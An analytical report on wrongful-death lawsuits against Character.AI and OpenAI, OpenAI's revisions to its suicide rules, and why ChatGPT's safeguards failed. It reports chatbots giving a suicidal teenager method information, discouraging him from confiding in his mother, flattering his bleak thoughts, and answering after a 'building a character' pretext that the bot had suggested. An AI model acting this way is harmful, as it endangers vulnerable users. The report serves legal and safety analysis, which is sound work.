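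That last exchange never mentions suicide and, taken alone, reads like a scene from a love story, so a classifier looking for talk of self-harm could easily have missed it. Garcia complained about things the characters wrote, including remarks about suicide on other occasions, but much of her case was about the product. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and offered characters that insisted they were real people. She alleged that Character Technologies had never built adequate safeguards, not that it had loosened existing ones.

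Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

On 21 May 2025, Conway dismissed the claim for emotional distress because the conduct had been directed at Sewell rather than his mother, who was not present, and had involved no physical contact. She let the other claims proceed. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app, supplied computing power suited to the startup's needs, and knew from its own researchers that such models could be dangerous. Conway did not decide whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over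 the two founders, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that question.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that a company may defend its customers' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point in the case.

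Conway's reason was that the defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected, without showing how the chatbots were similar. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves decisions about hateful content to an AI model has made any expressive choice.

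The ruling left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, and the defendants could have returned with a better argument later in the case. Instead, they and their supporters wanted a higher court to consider the question immediately. FIRE, a group that campaigns for free expression, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology produces them. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

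On 7 January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle this case and suits by other families, so no appeal court will review the judge's reasoning in this case unless the parties reopen it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or return to court. According to Fortune (2026), the companies disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability.

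Companies settle both strong and weak cases, so the agreement is little evidence of whether Garcia would have won. The speech ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow. When the ruling came out, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins might offer plaintiffs only "false hope", though he also thought the suits might overrun the AI industry. The settlement confirms neither prediction, but it shows that surviving a motion to dismiss can be enough to get a large company to settle.

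### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, gives the fullest account of their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar and the rules for teenage drivers. Later that autumn he wrote to it about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he told the chatbot that when he was anxious, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT answered that he was not alone, and that many people with such thoughts find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

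The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes with a mention of crisis services. In late March and early April he told it that he had tried to end his life, more than once, and uploaded photographs of injuries. It replied with sympathy, at times suggested medical attention, and continued the conversation.

Some of the most damaging passages concern Adam's family. On 27 March he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed to "make this space the first place where someone actually sees you". Shortly before, it had told him it was "wise" to avoid opening up to his mother for now. In his last days, after he said he did not want his parents to blame themselves, it offered to help him write them a letter. On his last night it answered practical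 questions about his preparations while indicating that it knew what they were for. Adam died on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his devices.

Edelson PC also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

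The figure of 1,275 may sound worse than it is. ChatGPT's replies tend to be longer than the messages they answer, and the lawyers do not separate harmful mentions of suicide from sentences that direct someone to a suicide hotline.

The flags are stronger evidence. If the numbers are right, OpenAI's software flagged danger hundreds of times, and nothing in the product responded by ending a conversation or alerting anyone. Even with a threshold of 90%, the company would have had 23 occasions to step in. The classifier also failed on Adam's last photograph, which it scored at 0% for self-harm. The Raines' lawyers add that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, but they write only that such an analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, so perhaps nobody ran one. On these facts, part of the failure lay in the classifiers and the lack of any response to their flags, and it would have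 occurred even under stricter written rules.

The family brings seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, and two allege negligence on the same points. A wrongful death claim covers the parents' own loss, and a "survival" claim covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived. The most unusual claim is under California's unfair competition law. The Raines argue that OpenAI's business breaks two other state laws, one making it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and one banning the practice of psychotherapy without a licence. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because its staff did not write the replies and, as far as the complaint shows, did not read the conversations while Adam was alive.

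Unlike Garcia, the Raines allege that the chatbot's maker loosened its safeguards. They say OpenAI twice relaxed its written rules on suicide before Adam's death. They also allege that Altman cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to launch it a day before a Google event.

The plaintiffs are seeking damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT. These changes include compulsory age checks, parental consent for minors, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, refusals that users cannot get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If the court granted all of this, it would in effect be deciding part of what ChatGPT must refuse.

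### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said his full chat history shows that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got past its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions. OpenAI argued that he broke its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits. OpenAI argued that the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

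The family's own complaint supports some of this. It quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal "since I was like 11", about five years before his death. It also says that ChatGPT once resisted a question and offered crisis resources, then answered after Adam wrote that he was building a character. A product that refers someone to help a hundred times has some working safeguards, and OpenAI can fairly say that the complaint does not convey how often they worked.

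Edelson PC had anticipated part of the defence in October. According to the firm, ChatGPT itself had suggested the excuse about fiction to Adam. In an earlier reply, it offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". The family says that when ChatGPT referred him to a crisis line, it would then continue the conversation. Jay Edelson, who leads the family's legal team, objected to OpenAI's answer, saying the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act. He added that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

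The family has the better argument about the evasion of safeguards. People have long used fiction as a pretext with chatbots, so OpenAI could have expected it, and a single sentence about a character should not outweigh months of messages in which Adam described his own suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's argument that Adam breached its terms also seems weak. The company sold him a monthly subscription from January 2025 at the latest, and the Raines allege that its system had his age on record.

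Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious obstacle for the family, because they bear on what would have happened without ChatGPT. How much a hundred referrals weaken the family's case depends on how many came at the dangerous moments and whether the chatbot gave harmful help afterwards. The transcripts would show this, but the public cannot read them in full.

The two sides also disagree about why the safeguards failed. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The family's lawyers accept this but call it a distraction from the change in the rules. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in the first exchange of a conversation.

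### The questions the courts must answer

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because strict liability applies only to products. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, while someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, even when they come in a physical object such as a book.

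In *Garcia*, Conway applied that distinction by treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age checks, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The court allowed him to treat the app as a product because he was not complaining about any idea the app expressed.

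OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review. California has precedents for both sides. In 2023 a state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product and dismissed a claim of negligent design. The same year, a federal judge in California considered social media platforms' features one at a time rather than classifying the platforms as a whole. The second approach would help the Raines, who object to ChatGPT's memory, its human manner and its habit of prolonging conversations. They also object to particular sentences in its replies, which are harder to classify as a product.

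If ChatGPT is a product, the family must show that its design was defective. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Most people would not expect a homework helper to advise a child to hide suicidal thoughts from his mother, so the first test seems to favour the Raines if they can prove that this happened as they describe.

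The second test raises the question of what OpenAI should have built instead. The Raines point to the flat refusals that they say OpenAI's rules once required, and to ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. The copyright example shows that OpenAI can make the model refuse when the company wants it to. But recognising a request for a book's text is much easier than deciding how to answer a distressed teenager. The refusal the lawyers quote also turns down only one request, without ending the conversation.

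It may also be hard to trace a harmful sentence to a particular design decision, because nobody at OpenAI wrote the replies. National Law Review cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses the words it does. This problem mostly does not apply to age checks, alerts to parents and automatic cut-offs, since engineers either build them or do not. The 377 flags may therefore help the family's case more than the most shocking quotations.

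The failure-to-warn claims allege that the companies knew of dangers and kept them from users. A manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or could have known about, and the family must show that a warning would have made a difference. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored the label or already understood the risk cannot win on this ground. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Conway found this sufficient at the first stage, without requiring Garcia to show that she habitually heeded warnings.

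The Raines make a similar allegation. They cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5, as evidence of what the company knew. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. These figures support the claim that the danger was discoverable, but they do not establish that OpenAI knew of it while Adam was alive. The company published them four months after his death, and his parents' lawyers only infer from them how it had tested GPT-4o before launch.

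Causation is probably the hardest issue for the families, because the law is reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's decision to die. In Florida, nobody has a duty to prevent a suicide unless they have taken the person into custody, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. Conway instead based a duty on the rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants released the app to the public knowing its dangers, and Conway found that releasing it that way would create such a risk.

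The Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, but not that it was the only one. His earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not defeat the claim by themselves, though they could if a jury concluded that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT. Those thoughts also help his parents argue that the danger was foreseeable, since a company whose software flags the same teenager's messages week after week can hardly claim otherwise. His parents would still have to prove causation, which requires a jury to decide what Adam would have done in different circumstances, and experts can give only opinions on that.

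OpenAI has invoked Section 230, which Conway's order in *Garcia* did not rule on. The law bars civil claims that would hold an online service liable for publishing someone else's content, and it has often protected social media companies from suits over what their users post. It fits ChatGPT's replies less well because OpenAI's own model composes them. OpenAI would have to persuade the court that a reply originates with the user who wrote the prompt, or with the people who wrote the model's training text.

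Free speech may come up again in California, and there too the families' best course is to challenge the product's features rather than its words. A claim about missing age checks or a missing cut-off looks more like a product liability claim, depends less on who wrote the content, and restricts speech less directly. Causation is harder to prove, however, because jurors can see how a sentence might have harmed a child who read it but can only guess whether an age check or an alert would have saved him.

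### One coordinated case and nine states

The Raines' suit is no longer a separate case. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had both represented Garcia, asked for it to be joined with seven suits of their own. Four of the seven concern deaths, and living plaintiffs brought the other three. The group includes adults, some of whom allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions.

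Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. By then the group had grown to twelve cases, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the issues that the cases share, which saves work and avoids contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it, but the order does not give their reasons. Murphy put every case on hold until a new judge took over, including any further argument about whether the complaints were legally sound. The hold also applied to the Raines' case, which they had filed more than two months before the others.

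The proceeding now includes 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, and whose father spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. As far as press reports show, by the start of December 2026 Schulman had not set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, on Section 230 or on free speech.

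State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compared these complaints and found that they share lawyers and large parts of their text.

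The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by presenting its products as safe when they were not, for example by rating its app as suitable for children from 12 or 13. The harms they cite include suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints extend well beyond chatbots' conversations with teenagers, and Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

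Bernard and Hendrix see this as the same approach that states used against Meta, which settled with them in August 2026. It has a practical advantage over the families' suits because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can concentrate on what the company told its customers and what it knew at the time. It may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death, so the states could win without any court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's suicide. Because the target is OpenAI's own marketing, defences based on Section 230 and on the free-speech status of ChatGPT's replies should also matter less.

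## Did OpenAI's changed rules on suicide contribute to Adam Raine's death?

Unlike the states suing OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. Their lawyers say this changes the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, according to Ostrovsky's TIME article *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (2025).

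OpenAI's written rules became looser between 2022 and May 2024, which may have contributed to Adam's death by keeping ChatGPT in conversations that it could not handle safely. The February 2025 change was much smaller than the lawyers suggest. Neither the May 2024 nor the February 2025 edition permitted the worst replies the family describes, so any explanation also has to cover why ChatGPT broke its rules and why OpenAI did not step in.

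### Three versions of the rules

OpenAI wrote the oldest text, the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, in July 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT. The document contains guidelines for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. Edelson PC reproduces the relevant passage in the family's complaint. The assistant had to refuse requests for "inappropriate content", which included hate, harassment, malware and self-harm, with a phrase such as "I can't answer that".

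The lawyers say this rule stayed in force until May 2024. But Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, so the July wording may not have lasted that long.

OpenAI published *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its Model Spec, on 8 May 2024. The draft separated rules, which users and developers could not override, from defaults, which they could. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule, while the guidance on talking to people in distress was a default.

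The 12 February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* kept the ban in the same words but moved it to a different section. It gave much fuller guidance on distress. ChatGPT was to acknowledge the user's feelings, praise signs of strength and "gently encourage" further support. OpenAI also added cautions, including one against normalising harmful behaviour.

| | July 2022 | 8 May 2024 | 12 February 2025 |
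|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI banned | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same sentence |
| Where the ban stood | In a list of inappropriate content | Under "Don't provide information hazards" | Under "Take extra care in risky situations" |
| Reply to a request for suicide methods | Refusal, if the request falls under the ban | Refusal and a pointer to help | Refusal, sympathy and a crisis line |
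| Reply to a person in distress | No separate instruction in the passage on inappropriate content | Let the person feel heard, encourage support, offer crisis resources, "not change or quit the conversation" | Similar, with more detail, and "never change or quit the conversation" |
| Who could override the ban | Not specified in that passage | Nobody in a conversation | Nobody in a conversation |

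The instruction not to quit the conversation sounds broader than OpenAI's examples make it. In one example, a user writes that they might kill themselves, and the reply OpenAI recommends expresses sympathy and gives the numbers of crisis services. In one of the replies that OpenAI marked as violations in 2025, the assistant says it is uncomfortable and proposes another subject. OpenAI apparently wanted to stop ChatGPT from brushing off a person in distress, but it set no limit on how long such a conversation could last.

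### How the lawyers connect the rules to the death

Edelson PC reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide or self-harm. On this reading, ChatGPT would have refused to discuss either with a teenager who confided in it, and the teenager could not have come to depend on it.

The firm alleges that OpenAI dropped this protection five days before it launched GPT-4o because refusals interrupted users' attachment to the product. The lawyers also argue that the new instructions contradicted each other, because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without enabling it. Jay Edelson told Ostrovsky that a computer with contradictory rules is going to have problems.

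The lawyers argue that the February 2025 edition made matters worse. Its new list of disallowed content covered targeted political manipulation and copyright infringement but did not name suicide. They say the edition also taught ChatGPT to acknowledge emotion, provide reassurance and continue the conversation, and that its replies to Adam followed this pattern, including those on the night he died.

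The lawyers' last piece of evidence is the growth in Adam's use. *News Alert* (2025), a press notice about the amended complaint, reports that he had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language. It puts the figures at 200 a day and 11% in March, and 300 a day and 17% in April. They conclude that the February change drew Adam into longer and darker conversations, which deepened his dependence and gave ChatGPT more opportunities to do harm.

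### What the rules prohibited

The 2022 text was narrower than the lawyers claim. It applied when a user requested a certain kind of content, which a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not done. It also didn't require ChatGPT to end the conversation, so the user could write again after a refusal.

Still, the old ban was broader in one respect that may matter here. It covered content that "depicts" self-harm, which, read literally, includes fiction. When ChatGPT resisted one of Adam's questions, he replied that he was building a character. Under the 2022 rule, that would have been no reason to answer. The later rules allowed a story to describe a suicide, provided it did not encourage or enable one. Realistic practical detail can enable a suicide even in a story, so ChatGPT's alleged reply was probably still a violation. But the later rules required ChatGPT to judge where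 description becomes assistance, which made that mistake easier to make.

OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions may have made it easier still. In a rule on illicit behaviour in the February 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The lawyers overstate the rule's effect when they argue that it left ChatGPT unable to establish whether a request was about suicide, because OpenAI also told the model, in the same edition, to consider context and, where available, the user's history. The assumption of good intentions also applied only if the intent was unclear. On Adam's last night, ChatGPT's replies indicated that it had recognised the purpose of his questions, so the assumption cannot explain those replies. It better explains why the story about a character worked.

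Most of the other alleged replies broke the later rules outright. Giving a suicidal teenager information about methods enables self-harm, and advising him not to confide in his mother discourages him from seeking support, which the rules told ChatGPT to encourage. The lawyers say that ChatGPT was following its routine when it told Adam he did not owe his parents survival, and they count that reply as the reassuring step. But OpenAI's guidance does not call for that kind of reassurance, and the February edition warned against normalising harmful behaviour. The replies resemble the guidance in their warm tone and in prolonging the conversation, but their advice contradicts it.

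The lawyers also reverse the order of priority. In both editions, the ban on encouraging self-harm took precedence over the advice to stay in the conversation, but *News Alert* describes staying in the conversation as the primary directive and the ban as secondary. In February 2025 the ban had the highest level of authority, "platform", while the advice on mental health conversations was a "user" default.

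OpenAI evidently thought the two instructions could be compatible. In its 2025 example of refusing a request for suicide methods, the assistant follows both in a single reply: it declines, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. It is much less certain that a model can do this for months with a user who keeps returning to the subject. Whether ending such conversations would be safer is partly a clinical question.

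The claim that OpenAI removed suicide from its disallowed content in February 2025 is misleading. The May 2024 edition of OpenAI's rules had no list called "disallowed content". Its ban on self-harm appeared under information hazards, next to the rule on weapons of mass destruction, and the February 2025 edition gave the self-harm ban its own heading. The new list of disallowed content included information hazards, and that rule still barred ChatGPT from giving detailed steps for activities that "could harm people". Instructions for suicide therefore arguably remained on the list, although it did not name suicide.

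The move may even have closed a loophole. In May 2024 OpenAI had written that, regardless of its other rules, the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyse material the user supplied. Taken literally, this included polishing a suicide note. In February 2025 OpenAI limited the exemption to "restricted" and "sensitive" content. Self-harm was now in neither category, so the exemption no longer overrode the ban.

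### The rise in Adam's use

The lawyers' usage figures show that Adam's conversations with ChatGPT became more frequent and more concerned with self-harm, but not that the February rules were responsible. There is no figure for February itself, so it is unclear whether the rise began before the 12th, on that day or weeks later.

Adam told ChatGPT in December that the possibility of suicide calmed him, and his family alleges that the chatbot was giving him information about methods by January. Some of the trouble therefore began before the February edition of the rules, though that edition could have made it worse.

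The figures are also hard to reconcile. If Adam sent an average of 300 messages a day in April and 17% of them contained self-harm language, he sent about 50 such messages a day, or more than 500 that month before he died on 11 April. Yet OpenAI's classifier flagged only 377 of his messages from December to April. The 300 may be the count for his busiest day, since Edelson PC writes elsewhere that he sent over 300 messages "in a single day in his final weeks". The lawyers may also have used a broader definition of self-harm language, or the classifier may have missed many messages. Without the underlying counts, the size of the increase is uncertain.

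Adam's illness could also explain the rise. A teenager who is becoming more depressed may spend more time with a chatbot and write about suicide more often, whatever rules the chatbot follows. Using a chatbot more may also deepen depression, and the two effects can reinforce each other. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research that included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, which is consistent with either effect.

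Another problem with the argument from usage is that the lawyers have before-and-after figures only for the smaller rule change, in February 2025, when OpenAI changed "not" to "never" and elaborated on existing guidance. The larger change came in May 2024, when OpenAI introduced the instruction to stay in the conversation. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly only that September, so his usage before and after the May change cannot be compared. For May 2024, the lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but do not yet have the records.

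### From the published text to the trained model

ChatGPT does not start following a new rule on the day OpenAI publishes it. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents already used in training. The company planned to give it to researchers and AI trainers who help produce training data. GPT-4o came out five days later, so its initial training cannot have used the finished text. Later updates may have used it, and Adam used the model after some of them.

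The same gap between rules and behaviour existed in February 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) measures how closely models follow their makers' published specifications. A further edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated the day Adam died, too late to have affected him.

OpenAI may also have changed its training well before it changed its written rules. In August 2025 it stated that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to "shift into supportive, empathic language". If that is true, ChatGPT had stopped giving bare refusals more than a year before GPT-4o, and the May 2024 text mostly put an existing practice in writing. That would undermine the claim that OpenAI abandoned a refusal rule to help launch GPT-4o, though it would not show that the practice was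 safe.

OpenAI made this statement on the day the Raines sued, when it had a strong incentive to present its record favourably. But the claim is specific enough to check against the company's training records and older models.

### Long conversations and the tests that missed them

OpenAI's own explanation centres on multi-turn degradation, in which a model behaves less safely as a conversation gets longer. A language model bases each new reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one unsafe reply can make another more likely. In its notes on GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI describes using this effect in testing by inserting bad replies from earlier models into very long conversations.

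Such a weakness would appear in conversations like Adam's. According to Edelson PC, he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day. But the lawyers also say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in the first exchange of a conversation. If so, length alone cannot explain those replies, although the memory feature may have carried some of the earlier relationship into each new conversation.

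Memory could also have protected him, because it had recorded his age and his reliance on the chatbot. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT used a detailed psychological profile to hold Adam's attention, and that OpenAI had programmed it to ignore the accumulated evidence of his suicidal intent. Both could be true if memory influenced the tone of the replies more than how cautious they were. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how a model could respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

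The best public measurement of GPT-4o's weakness is the drop in its self-harm score from 100% on an older test to 73.5% on a newer one. The family's lawyers take these scores from the GPT-5 System Card, OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), also from August, reports matching scores and explains that the newer test uses longer and less straightforward conversations. In that test, an automated grader judged about one in four of GPT-4o's replies unsafe.

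This drop can't be attributed to length alone, because OpenAI also made the new test harder in other ways. OpenAI describes its later tests of this type as closer to a "worst case", so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed one in four real users. The report does not make clear which version of GPT-4o OpenAI tested, and the model Adam used may have done better or worse.

The scores for other subjects are evidence that the changed suicide rules were not the main explanation. GPT-4o's score on requests for help with violent crime fell even further, from 100% to 63.3%. The family does not allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on violent crime, and the February 2025 edition still required ChatGPT to refuse such requests. If GPT-4o did badly in long conversations on that subject too, a general weakness in its training is a more likely cause than a change to one rule.

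OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 90.1% on self-harm instructions in the harder test. The two models may have learned from different versions of the rules, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests OpenAI could train a model to follow its ban on enabling self-harm much more reliably without restoring the 2022 wording.

Inadequate testing could explain how the harmful replies reached the public, though it did not itself produce them. A team that tested only single questions would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to delay the model's release. OpenAI introduced the harder test after Adam's death and later, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, added tests that simulate long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

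### Flattery, and flags without a response

Sycophancy would explain the tone of many replies. ChatGPT agreed with Adam's bleakest thoughts. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, it approved of his not confiding in her. A model that has learned to please its users could well do this, even under a rule to encourage outside support.

However, the best-known case of sycophancy, an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, cannot have contributed, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned the same update, which OpenAI later withdrew.

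Earlier versions of ChatGPT may also have been sycophantic, though less so. The New York Times reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's executives were already receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. It is therefore plausible that sycophancy contributed to Adam's death, but nobody has published a measurement of how sycophantic the model was in the weeks when he was in most danger.

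The lack of any response to the flags on Adam's messages is a separate failure, and may be partly due to how OpenAI had set up its reviews. In August 2025 OpenAI said its system sent users who planned to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban accounts and, in the most serious cases, contact the police. It described no such review for users who planned to harm themselves, and said it did not refer those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

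OpenAI's classifiers could block a reply that went against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. But no one has shown that a flag on one of Adam's own messages alerted a person. The 2022 guidelines did not provide for such alerts, so restoring those guidelines would not have added them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had removed an earlier alert system, so this safeguard appears to have been missing from the start.

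The rule change could have contributed alongside some of these causes. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide, and the model became less cautious in long conversations, then the rule increased the time users spent in the conditions where the model was least safe. Edelson PC makes a version of this argument, which is more persuasive than the claim that OpenAI permitted the replies. But the argument assumes that the older training kept such conversations short, and the 2022 text alone is not enough to establish that.

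### What discovery could settle

Discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records, could answer much of this. So far, reporters have also depended on the family's side. The Washington Post, quoted by Currier (2025), used an analysis of Adam's account by the family's lawyers, and Tuquero (2025) used portions of the transcripts that the family provided.

The most useful documents would be OpenAI's instructions to the people who wrote and rated training answers between 2022 and 2025. If raters had to favor flat refusals over supportive conversation with suicidal users until May 2024, and the reverse afterwards, the family's account would be much stronger. If they had favored supportive conversation since early 2023, as OpenAI's statement implies, publishing the Model Spec probably changed little. The company's deployment records would show which version of GPT-4o Adam was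 using on each date, and whether OpenAI had trained any version on the February 2025 text before he died.

Daily figures for Adam's use would show when the increase began. Comparable figures for other users who talked to ChatGPT about their mental health would be even more useful. If a new version prolonged such conversations, many of those users should have started spending more time on them at about the same time. A rise in Adam's use alone would suggest that the cause lay in his own circumstances.

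Internal messages about engagement could show why OpenAI changed its rules, which matters for the charge of intentional misconduct, but not that the change affected Adam. The important records about the flags are those that show what OpenAI meant to happen at each score, and whether anyone had proposed an alert or a cut-off for users at risk of suicide.

Experts could also send Adam's messages from the dangerous moments to preserved versions of the model from before and after each rule change. They would repeat each test many times, because a model's answers vary, and would run it with the full conversation, with the message alone, and with the memory feature on and off. Unsafe replies that appeared only with the full conversation would point to multi-turn degradation. If the message alone produced them, the fault would lie in the training. If an older version refused where a newer one complied,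 this would show OpenAI's training had become looser, and the instructions to raters could then show whether the new rules were the reason.

Even this experiment cannot show what Adam would have written or done if ChatGPT's earlier answers had been different. He wrote each message in response to what ChatGPT had just told him, and a replay can only show how another version would have answered those same messages.

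## How common are these harms, and how many can be put down to chatbots?

Although no experiment can settle Adam Raine's case, researchers could compare large groups of users whose chatbots followed different rules and estimate how many deaths the difference accounts for. Nobody is known to have done this. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk. Most available figures count people in distress, and the few studies with a comparison group measure loneliness, mood or language instead of deaths.

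### How many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT

The largest estimates come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives the share of users and of messages that showed certain warning signs. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* calculates that 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

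| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

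One of the two percentages for suicide is a share of users, and the other is a share of messages. The share of messages is smaller despite its broader definition, because even a person in crisis sends many messages about other subjects. Adding the rows would count some users more than once, since some show more than one warning sign. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overcount, since many of the same people probably return week after week.

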